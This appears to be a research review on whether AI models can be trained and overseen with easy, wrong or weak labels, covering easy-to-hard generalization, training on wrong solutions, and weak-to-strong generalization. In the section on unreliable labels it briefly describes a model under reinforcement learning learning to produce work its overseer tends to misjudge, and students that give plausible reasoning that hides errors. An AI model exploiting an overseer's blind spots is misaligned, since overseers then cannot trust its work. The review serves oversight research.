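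Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy question given that it solved the hard one:

Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ),

where P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are its chances of solving the easy and hard questions in pair *i*. Suppose there are two pairs. A model solves the easy questions with probabilities 1 and 0.5, and the hard ones with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. Its score is (0.8 + 0.2) / 1.2, or 83%. GPT-4 Turbo, the most consistent of the models tested, averaged 92.2% across mathematics, programming and following instructions. Its mistakes on easy questions included carrying on after it had reached the right answer and using Thursday's figure where the question needed Tuesday's.

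Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share that were hard. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. This supports including some hard tasks, but it doesn't directly test whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, because the consistency score measures success on easy questions. The hard problems also had longer solutions, so 2,500 of them contained more supervised reasoning and would have cost more to write.

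### Why the studies disagree

The four groups measured different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Difficulty judged from | Models trained | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Six human measures, one model-based | Mainly base models | Training on hard questions, and no training |
| Kordi and colleagues | Answers of thousands of models | Models already trained to follow instructions | The same model before fine-tuning |
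| Ding and colleagues | Student results, chess ratings or models' answers | GPT-3.5-Turbo and a chess model | Training on mixed difficulties |
| Yang and colleagues | Pairs in which one question extends the other | Llama-3-8B | Other mixtures of easy and hard problems |

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to whether a study measures difficulty for people or for models. Many questions that people find easy are hard for models. A training set of questions that are easy for people may therefore cover much of the range of difficulty for a model, and its apparent carry-over to hard questions would come partly from the hard questions already in it. This would be good news for an overseer, who needs tasks that people can label correctly and has no reason to avoid those that are hard for the model. But it cannot be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found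 high recovery with their model-based measure of difficulty.

The choice of comparison probably matters more. Suppose a model scores 60% on hard questions before training, and 61% after either easy or hard training. Hase and colleagues would correctly report that easy training recovered 100% of the gap, and Kordi and colleagues would correctly report a gain of one point. Recovery shows how easy labels compare with hard ones, which an overseer choosing between them needs to know, but it does not show whether either kind improves the model enough to be worth collecting. Kordi and colleagues did not calculate recovery because they trained each model on all the questions in a bin and tested it only on other bins, so they had no score for a model trained and tested on the same bin.

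Kordi and colleagues also started from models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. Such models can already answer exam questions, so a few hundred more examples help them less, and fine-tuning can make them worse however easy or hard the examples are. Training on the solutions supplied with MATH made every model significantly worse, so the researchers had to replace those solutions with correct ones that the models themselves had written. Some of the losses on other benchmarks may have a similar cause. ARC, GSM8K, MATH and MuSR also had only about 75 to 130 questions per bin. But small bins cannot explain the results on MMLU-Pro, which had about 1,200 questions per bin, and harm from fine-tuning does not by itself explain why nearby bins did better than distant ones.

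The studies agree on the effect of a large gap in difficulty. Recovery fell when Hase and colleagues trained on 3rd-grade instead of 8th-grade examples, and Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that this fits their own results. Kordi's team used ten difficulty bins, so they could examine wider and finer gaps than a simple split into easy and hard allows.

The training method also matters. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models on 802 simpler cases of a planning task. Every method they tried improved results on harder cases except ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used. A form of reinforcement learning worked best. In the same study, training gave almost no benefit, and sometimes did harm, when the test presented a familiar procedure in a different representation. A change of form may therefore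 be a bigger obstacle than an increase in difficulty. Undergraduate and research proofs are at least both written as mathematical prose.

Memorization could have skewed the results of the two main studies in opposite directions, since neither group could rule out that the models had seen the test questions during pretraining. If a few easy examples are enough to make a base model recite memorized answers, easy and hard training will look equally good. If a model already recites those answers before fine-tuning, it has nothing to gain, so carry-over will look weak. Hase and colleagues recommend using questions written after a model's pretraining, which would show whether memorization affected the results.

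Supervised fine-tuning on exam questions is only one way to use easy labels. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that reward models trained on easy tasks can generalize to hard ones even where the models producing the answers do not. Pikus and colleagues (2025), however, got the best results from reinforcement learning on the hardest examples.

### Does easy training reveal skill or add it?

Llama-2-70b cannot have learned college physics from ten school-level questions. Hase and colleagues think easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by steering it toward answers it internally represents as true. If so, easy labels should work well on tasks within the model's latent ability and help little with tasks beyond it.

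The examples might also help only by showing the model the format of the test. To check, the researchers filled prompts with trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is on a sunny day. If only format mattered, every prompt would have worked equally well. But accuracy varied, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin, so format can't be the whole explanation. The variation is also in slight tension with the idea that examples of any difficulty draw out the same skill. On StrategyQA, hard examples did not help Llama-2-70b at all when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

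In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked at where this kind of training stops working. They sorted the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, into four levels according to how well various models did on them. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on other problems, using correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length and checks its own work.

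Training on 1,000 solutions raised accuracy on medium problems from 14% to 93%. Solutions from a single field, such as algebra or geometry, worked about as well as a mixture. Short solutions, or solutions in the style of another model, worked less well. The model seems to have learned to reason carefully and at length, which let it use mathematics it had already learned. Training on only 100 solutions, however, lowered accuracy on the easiest problems from 72% to 41%, which is another reason to be cautious about losses in studies with small training sets.

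Hard problems needed far more data. Accuracy rose from 1% to 28% with 1,000 solutions and to about 50% with 10,000 or 20,000. A public model trained on about a million reached 65%. Choosing training problems that resembled the test problems helped less than doubling the number of random ones. Accuracy on the four hardest problems stayed at or near zero with all of these amounts of data. Current models solve much harder problems than these, so the limit came from training a 2024 model to copy worked solutions.

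Much of the gain from the extra data on hard problems was in reliability. One hard problem breaks down into four parts, which a model trained on about 800 solutions got right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 19% chance of getting all four right. With 32 attempts at each problem, some of the models trained on 1,000 solutions solved as many of the 30 problems as DeepSeek-R1 did with eight attempts, though their average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower.

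Training only on easy tasks may leave a model unreliable on long ones. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a three-step problem 86% of the time, but a twenty-step problem only 36% of the time. The remaining errors rarely show up on short tasks, so an overseer who uses only short tasks has few chances to correct them. A judge trained on two-page proofs could have the same trouble with a forty-page proof, even if it understands every kind of argument the proof uses.

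Researchers can also measure how much information a model needs before it can use what it knows. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. They then let the program use a model's parameters without counting them toward its length. If the shortest program becomes much shorter, the model already contained most of what the task requires. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team looked for short programs by compressing prompts, training examples and small changes to the model's parameters.

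A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong results on some of the tasks tested, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. But getting the best performance from a model with only pretraining typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Further training by the developer reduced the program size needed for the same performance by several orders of magnitude. These sizes are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist. The results suggest that a base model can have a skill that a handful of easy labels will only partly bring out, and that a finished commercial model may need very few labels to show nearly all it can do.

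Testing a model before training does not reveal which situation a team is in, because a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to tell them apart by tracking how surprised the model is by each new label during training. Surprise here has a precise meaning. It is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, in bits. Their measure adds up how far the surprise at each label exceeds the finished model's average on new examples:

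Σ (surprise at label *i* − average surprise after training).

Suppose the finished model averages 0.2 bits of surprise per label. If it guessed between two answers, at 1 bit each, for only the first 20 labels, its total surprise above that average is 20 × 0.8, or 16 bits. If it kept guessing for 1,000 labels before learning the task, the total is at least 800 bits. A large improvement with a small total suggests that the model already had the skill, while a large total suggests that the labels had to teach it. Random labels give a total near zero because they don't make the model better at predicting new ones. Learning the answer format can also reduce surprise early, so a quick gain doesn't prove that the model had a hidden skill.

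The proof-marking team could train judges on 50, 200 and 800 undergraduate proofs and test each on a small, carefully marked set of research proofs. If accuracy jumps at 50 and then stays level, the easy labels have probably elicited what they can, and the remaining hours should go to something else. If accuracy is still climbing at 800, it is worth marking more undergraduate proofs. The test set needs enough examples of faults specific to research, such as invented citations. Donoway and colleagues show that what a model learns about rare cases adds little to its average performance, so average accuracy on ordinary proofs would barely reflect whether the judge can catch these faults.

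## Wrong solutions to hard problems against correct solutions to their parts

Hase et al. trained models on easy questions unrelated to the hard ones, but an overseer can also look for easier tasks inside a hard problem. He et al. cut hard mathematics problems into parts, then compared training on mostly correct solutions to the parts with training on mostly wrong solutions to the whole problems. Training on the whole problems worked better, even when 90% of the solutions reached a wrong answer. But most of the reasoning in those solutions was sound, and the whole problems lost their advantage when it was not.

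### Cutting up the problems

The researchers collected problems with full worked solutions. More than half came from Chinese school exercises, and most of the rest were modelled on American competitions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, split each problem into two or three subtasks and took their solutions from the original solution. The researchers then removed subtasks that lacked necessary information, took fewer than three steps, or repeated the original problem with different numbers. In a small sample, the hard solutions averaged 13 steps and the subtask solutions six.

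One of the problems concerns an arithmetic sequence that starts at 1 and whose first, second and fifth terms form a geometric sequence. The solver has to find the common difference, derive a second sequence from a formula for its running total, combine the two into a third sequence, and add up its terms. One subtask gives the common difference as 2 and requires a formula for the arithmetic sequence. The solution to the other finds the fifth term of the second sequence. Neither subtask involves finding the common difference or combining the sequences, which are arguably the hardest parts of the problem.

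To obtain wrong solutions, He and colleagues had an OpenAI model attempt every task three times. (They name GPT-4o as the source of the wrong hard solutions in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another.) They dropped any task the model got right every time. Each remaining task had a correct solution and a wrong one in a similar style, so the researchers could swap them to set the share of wrong answers anywhere from 0% to 100%. The final sets contained 42,274 hard problems and 67,328 subtasks.

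The student was Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 164,162 easier problems, mostly at elementary- and middle-school level, and then trained a separate copy on each version of the two sets. The experiment therefore measured what hard problems or subtasks add for a model already trained on many easier problems. This may have disadvantaged the subtasks, because they were closer to that earlier training.

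### Hard problems did better on all five tests

He and colleagues tested the models on 500 competition problems from MATH, 213 olympiad problems, 163 problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, 220 from the SAT and 118 from the Chinese college entrance exam. Hard-task solutions with 90% wrong answers beat subtask solutions with 10% wrong answers by about 11 points on MATH and 16.9 points on the Chinese exam. On several tests, they even beat subtask solutions that were all correct.

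The share of wrong answers made little difference. Across error rates, accuracy on MATH varied by 4.6 points with solutions to hard problems and 9.4 points with solutions to subtasks, and it did not fall steadily as errors increased. A score of around 45% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points either way, so much of the 4.6-point variation could be chance. The 11-point advantage of hard problems is less likely to be.

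Hase and colleagues found that easy data became the better choice once about a fifth of the hard labels were wrong, but that test used multiple-choice answers rather than worked solutions, which can be mostly right. In the experiment by He and colleagues, some of the supposedly wrong solutions were entirely right. When the researchers checked 60 of the wrong hard solutions by hand, only 54 met their requirements, and most of the other six had correct reasoning and answers. A training set described as 90% wrong was therefore probably a little over 80% wrong.

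### Wrong steps matter more than wrong answers

He and colleagues next measured how bad the wrong solutions were. They counted a step as wrong if it was illogical or irrelevant to the steps before it, but not if it merely used a wrong number from an earlier step. (Pandit and colleagues do count such steps as wrong, so their figures are not comparable.) By this measure, only 11.7% of the steps in GPT-4o-mini's wrong solutions were wrong. Most of these solutions contained a single mistake.

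The researchers then had four other models solve the same hard problems. These models gave about as many wrong answers, but their reasoning was much worse.

| Source of hard solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong steps in a sample of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Set at 80% or 90% for comparison | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 81.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88.5% | 34.7% |
| Command-R-2024-08 | 87.7% | 40.0% |
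| Command-R-2024-03 | 91.3% | 62.6% |

The student scored 32.8% on MATH after training on solutions from Cohere's Command-R-2024-08, and 44.8% after training on the GPT-4o-mini set with 90% wrong answers. It did worse after training on Llama-3-70B's solutions than after training on a GPT-4o-mini set in which every answer was wrong. He et al. report that the gap on MATH could reach 30 points at similar rates of wrong answers.

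Hard problems can be the worse choice. Training on subtask solutions with 10% wrong answers gave about 34% on MATH, slightly more than training on the hard solutions from Command-R-2024-08. Subtasks also beat the hard solutions from Command-R-2024-03 on four of the five tests. For this student, hard problems seem to have lost their advantage on MATH when around 40% of the steps in wrong solutions were wrong. This estimate is rough because the models that wrote the solutions also differ in how clearly and fully they explain their work.

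Wrong steps don't explain why hard problems beat correct subtasks. About one step in ten was wrong in the hard set with 90% wrong answers, while a fully correct subtask set had none. He et al. point out that a single mistake makes up a larger share of a short solution. Wrong hard solutions averaged 1.36 bad steps out of 13.08, and wrong subtask solutions 1.14 out of 5.96. This may be why wrong answers did more harm in the subtask data, but it can't explain the poor results of subtasks with few or no wrong answers.

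The amount of reasoning may be part of the explanation. Judging by average solution lengths, the hard set had about 550,000 steps and the subtask set about 400,000. Even with 90% wrong answers, the hard set would have contained about 490,000 sound steps, more than the subtask set had in total. It may also matter that whole solutions show how to get from one part of a problem to the next. Although the two sets covered the same problems, they differed in the amount of reasoning, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

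The subtasks had one unrealistic advantage because GPT-4o-mini was given the correct solution to each problem it divided. An overseer who cannot solve a problem may divide it badly, and correct solutions to the parts would then be less useful than they were here.

The result also depends on using worked solutions as labels, whereas the proof-marking team's labels are only verdicts. The team might get some of the same protection by having experts write out their reasons and training the judge on those too, since an expert who misses a gap on page nine may still explain correctly why the first eight pages are valid.

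### Adding the parts to the whole

The researchers also trained models on hard problems and subtasks together. They recommend this combination, but the gains were small. When half of the hard answers were wrong, adding correct subtask solutions raised average accuracy over the five tests from 35.4% to 36.0%. When 80% were wrong, it raised the average from 33.6% to 35.6%. Across the seven mixtures they tried, the average gain ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points. (The results for one mixture are identical on every test to those for a different training set, probably because of a copying error.)

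On tests of this size, chance could easily move the average by two points. Mixtures also lowered some scores. For example, adding correct subtasks to the half-wrong solutions for hard problems reduced MATH accuracy from 47.8% to 45.8%. Mixing looks a little better compared with other ways of getting more out of the same problems. Training for twice as long on the half-wrong solutions lowered the average to 33.0%, and adding rephrased copies of them lowered it to 34.6%.

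Subtasks did not make up for bad reasoning in the hard solutions. With subtasks added, the student scored 46.8% on MATH using hard solutions from GPT-4o-mini, 31.2% using those from Llama-3-70B, and 24.6% using those from Command-R-2024-03.

### Later experiments with wrong solutions

Since then, several groups have trained models entirely on solutions with wrong answers. They did not repeat the comparison with subtasks, but their results help test whether wrong solutions are useful because their steps are sound. An early paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found that training on incorrect samples had little effect on performance, and that the structure of the reasoning mattered much more than the content of individual steps.

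Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, used teachers smaller than their students. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Google model. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, compared correct and wrong solutions in mathematics and in a general academic exam. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled 48,000 solutions to 3,000 mathematics problems and trained students separately on the 22,222 with correct answers and the 25,778 with wrong ones. The table gives one or two results from each study. The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row.

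| Study and test | Student | Before training | Wrong solutions only | Correct solutions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, average of five tests | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.7% | 43.8% | 50.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, average of five tests | Qwen2.5-32B | 38.9% | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Chandra and colleagues, Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 21% | 38% |
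| Tian and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Yu and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 43.2% | 42.8% |

In most of these comparisons, wrong solutions improved the student more than half as much as correct ones did. The first row is the most encouraging for a weak overseer. The teacher averaged 30.9% on the same tests, about the same as the student before training, but its wrong solutions raised the student's score by 13 points.

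Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target number, is the main exception among these tests. The answer requires an exact sequence of operations, and all three models that Chandra and colleagues tried learned much less from wrong solutions than from correct ones.

When Yu and colleagues retested their models on the training problems, the 4-billion-parameter student had improved by 21.5 points after training on only wrong answers, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones. The student trained on wrong answers had apparently learned to work through problems more carefully, rather than simply memorizing the answers. Such improvement would be less likely if every solution to a problem made the same mistake, because the student could then learn that mistake.

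### How bad can the reasoning be?

The wrong solutions in these studies were often close to correct. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of theirs contained only a late arithmetic slip or a similar local mistake. Tian and colleagues had another AI model classify the errors in their 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions, and it put 2,599 in a category called "Evaluation System". The name suggests that many of these solutions were marked wrong because the marking was faulty. If so, the near-tie between correct and wrong mathematics solutions is weak evidence about bad reasoning.

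The same doubt applies to Tian and colleagues' most striking result, that students trained on wrong mathematics solutions did 10 to 15 points better on general reasoning tests than students trained on correct ones. They attribute this to the greater variety of the wrong solutions. But if many were counted as wrong only because of how they were marked, the two sets may have differed mainly in their problems or answer formats. Less than a quarter of the errors on the academic exam were of this kind, and there all four Qwen students did 2 to 5 points better on general reasoning tests when trained on correct solutions, though a Llama student did slightly better with wrong ones.

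Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues describe a problem about counting the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. A model counted some combinations twice and missed others, but happened to reach the right answer, 9. The researchers read ten of the Google model's solutions that had correct answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. Comparing "correct" with "wrong" solutions may therefore understate how much good reasoning matters.

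Two experiments varied the quality of the reasoning more directly. Chandra and colleagues asked the Google model to write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached correct answers. The 2-billion-parameter student scored 23% on MATH when none of its training solutions were wrong throughout, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were, which is below the 12% it scored before training.

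In the other experiment, Yu, Wang and Wang (*Stepwise-Querying*, 2026) added solutions with wrong answers to a set of correct ones and tested four students on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Wrong solutions with many valid steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 points, while those with few valid steps lowered it for every student. Both experiments support He and colleagues' explanation and avoid the problem of comparing solutions by different models.

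### Easy problems with full solutions

Yu and colleagues also found that hard problems may not be necessary. They selected problems that the student already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for an 8-billion-parameter student and 643 for a 14-billion-parameter one. They sampled many solutions to each problem to match the amount of training data in their main experiment. Training on these problems worked about as well as training on 3,000 random ones. In a separate test, 500 problems with many solutions each were about as useful as 16,000 problems with a few solutions each.

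This suggests that the subtasks used by He and colleagues may have worked badly as training data because their solutions were short and left out the links between parts, not because the subtasks were easy. But the evidence is indirect. The students in the later study had not yet learned to write out long solutions, so they could gain a lot from almost any good example, whereas Llama-3-8B had trained on 164,162 worked solutions before it saw the subtasks. "Easy" also meant easy for the student, and an overseer might still find some of those problems hard to check.

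A team with few correct solutions may benefit from adding wrong ones. With 512 correct solutions, Yu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 20.4% to 26.4% by adding five wrong solutions for every correct one. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

Experts' solutions may need rewriting before a model can learn well from them. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter student scored 17% on MATH after training on correct solutions written by people, two points less than after training on a model's wrong solutions. When the Google model paraphrased the human solutions, the student's score rose to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter student's score rose from 30% to 37%. The researchers think a model learns more easily from solutions that are closer to how it usually writes.

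### Correct answers can hide bad reasoning

Nearly all of these studies judge the student by its final answers or by whether its code passes tests, so a student could score well despite having picked up bad habits from wrong solutions. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) trained question-answering models on examples with wrong intermediate steps but correct final answers. On one task, these models gave better final answers than models trained on correct steps, but their intermediate steps were less accurate.

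Good training material does not always prevent this. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined student models that had learned to imitate a stronger model's medical reasoning. Before training, 31.1% of the steps in which they proposed possible diagnoses contained errors; afterwards, 61.8% did. Error rates for other kinds of reasoning step rose by about 16 to 20 percentage points. Many of the faulty steps sounded plausible, and a student model could wrongly rule out a disease and still choose the right answer.

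Such mistakes would be serious in a proof judge even when its verdict is right, because mathematicians need to know where a proof fails. Before the team relies on cheap, flawed explanations of research proofs, it should check the judge's verdicts and also have experts read a sample of its reasons.

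## Training on hard tasks with unreliable labels

A capable model trained on an overseer's verdicts can become more accurate than the overseer, even when many of the verdicts are wrong and even though a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong solution, contains no sound steps to learn from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and found that the model also copies some of its overseer's mistakes. The risk is greater under reinforcement learning, because the model may learn to produce work that its overseer tends to misjudge.

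### Students that outperform their overseers

Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. They could not test this directly, so they used small models in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels and used it as the overseer, to label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, is

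(student − overseer) / (ceiling − overseer).

It works like the measure Hase and colleagues used, but its baseline is the overseer's score instead of the untrained model's, so a student that only matches its overseer scores zero.

The models were all pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak overseers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the overseer was not much smaller than they were, but almost nothing with the smallest overseers. Larger students also recovered less of the gap on these puzzles than smaller ones.

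The worst results came from reward modelling, which meant predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when overseer and student were close in size. This is the most worrying result in the study because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers use human feedback. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

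The researchers could not explain why reward modelling did so badly. Recovery rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which replies people preferred. This suggests that the student may have had the relevant knowledge but not used it until it had trained on the conversations.

Adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective helped much more on language tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a student whenever it departs from a label. The term Burns and colleagues added rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when the label contradicts it. With the smallest overseer and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning with smaller students and made little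 difference on some tasks. It relies on the student's initial predictions being better than the overseer's labels, which an overseer can't easily check on truly hard tasks.

The students copied some of their overseers' mistakes. They agreed with their overseers more often than the overseers were right, which could not happen if the students had always answered correctly. When the student was much larger than the overseer, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

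Training on weak labels may prepare a student to learn from good ones, even if it copies some mistakes. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the student's internal activations. The classifier was 72% accurate when the student had no fine-tuning and 78% when it had already trained on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. This fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that, at middling budgets, the best approach is to buy many cheap labels first and some correct ones afterwards.

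### Why some errors wash out

Suppose an expert scoring proofs out of ten rates those in dense notation 1 point too high and the rest 1 point too low. The expert also makes slips, unrelated to anything in the proof, that add or subtract 2 points. The average squared error is 1² + 2², or 5.

A student that learns from enough of these scores will pick up the notation bonus, because the notation is part of its input. It can't predict the slips, so they average out. Its squared error is 1, and its average squared disagreement with the expert's scores, called the misfit, is 4. The expert's squared error is 5, so the student improves on the expert by exactly the misfit. If the notation bonus were 2 points and the slips only 1, the expert's squared error would still be 5, but the student's would be 4.

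Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this result:

student's error ≤ overseer's error − misfit.

Their proof is geometric. Each possible way of scoring proofs is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their scores. The scoring rules that the student can learn form a region, and training picks the point in that region closest to the overseer's scoring. They assume that the region contains the true scores and is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

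The overseer, the student and the truth form a triangle. The angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, moving the student slightly toward the truth would also bring it closer to the overseer, but training has already found the closest point. When the angle is exactly 90 degrees, Pythagoras' theorem gives overseer's error = misfit + student's error. When the angle is wider, the overseer's error is larger than that sum, so the student's error is lower than the overseer's by more than the misfit.

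The region is convex if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by combining several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

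The assumption that the student can represent the correct answers matters more. A student too simple for a task will also disagree with its overseer a lot, without being any better. For a student that learns by a simple linear rule, Li and Cai show that its gain over the overseer is the overseer error that the student filters out, minus the error the student would make even with perfect labels. They construct two situations that look identical to anyone without correct labels. In one, training on the overseer's labels leaves the student's squared error 1 point higher than the overseer's, and in the other 3 points lower. So an overseer can't conclude from a student's disagreement with the labels that the student has improved.

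A weak model gives the same wrong answer every time it sees the same question, so its mistakes do not average out over repeated labels. Many of these mistakes do not follow a simple bias either. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that a student can still correct them if it treats similar examples alike. Suppose a student sees ten proofs as so similar that it gives them all the same verdict. If the overseer has marked three of them wrongly, the student matches the most labels by giving all ten the verdict that the other seven received, and it gets all ten right. If the overseer has marked seven wrongly, the student gets all ten wrong and does worse than its overseer.

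The outcome also depends on how the student represents the examples. Lang and colleagues describe a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can match the rule perfectly by looking for those two words, and then it learns nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole sentences does better than the rule on the reviews the rule covers, and reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

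For the proof-marking team, this means an unfamiliar theorem does little harm if only one expert in five has never heard of it, but serious harm if nobody on the team has heard of it. Burns and colleagues found some evidence for this in early experiments with artificial errors, where student models generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of their overseers' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but they warn that it may not hold for human overseers. The overseers in their experiments were small models, whose errors the students had not learned to predict in pretraining. Models do learn from human writing, though, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included. Those mistakes may therefore be among the easiest patterns for them to learn.

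### Choosing which weak labels to trust

If particular labels cause the damage, a team can try to find and drop them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) do this with a small network that reads the overseer model's internal activations as it finishes an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They train this network on a dataset with correct labels, then apply it to a dataset that lacks them. The student learns only from the labels that score highest. The table compares this with training on an equal number of weak labels chosen without the filter, and with training on correct labels.

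| Student and subject | Overseer | Student before training | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

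Filtering helped the OLMo student a lot, as it had learned almost nothing from unfiltered labels. The Qwen students got most of their improvement without filtering. Burns and colleagues used the overseer's score as the baseline, which can credit training with ability the student already had. By their formula, Qwen3-14B had recovered 78% of the gap before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by using the student's own score before training as the baseline.

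The filter tends to keep easier examples, so it moves training part of the way from hard tasks to easy ones. In general knowledge, 98% of the labels it kept were correct, but on the harder mathematics set only 69% were. The filter also needs reliable labels to start with, which in mathematics came from an easier set of problems. The proof-marking team could copy this design by using undergraduate proofs to learn when an AI judge is likely to be wrong, then filtering that judge's verdicts on research proofs. But the filter worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also can't screen the experts' own marks, because it relies on a model's activations.

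*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) relies on agreement between labellers instead. It deals with biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene changes the activity of another. Several AI labellers mark each step of a model's reasoning. Some judge the step directly, and others continue from it many times and count how often they reach the right answer. The researchers measure how much the labellers agree on that step and, separately, on the 20 most similar steps. They then sort the labels into four groups by whether agreement is high or low on each measure.

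The researchers then select examples so that no group dominates, and can leave less useful groups out of the training objective. The resulting reward model was competitive despite being trained on fewer labelled steps. The method applies Lang and colleagues' idea about similar examples, but the labellers had the correct final answer to each question, which nobody would have for an open problem.

An overseer can also criticize an answer without knowing the right one, for example by suggesting that the model check a boundary case or a missing condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a weak model criticizes a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revises. In one test on 60 competition problems, criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40% of them itself, raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems solved. With a different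 pair of models, the share of instruction-following tasks completed rose from 61.6% to 72.1%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose by only 1.5 points.

Some of this improvement may come from letting the stronger model reconsider its answer, since the comparison did not include revision without a critique. Bad critiques also hurt performance. The researchers reused critiques that had led the model to abandon a correct answer, applying them to its other attempts at the same question. The model then solved 68.2% of the science questions within four tries, compared with 74.8% without critiques. To train the stronger model, Jin and colleagues kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so this part of their method again needs an answer key.

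The largest improvement came in predicting preferences between chatbot replies, the area where Burns and colleagues had done worst. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The overseer had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

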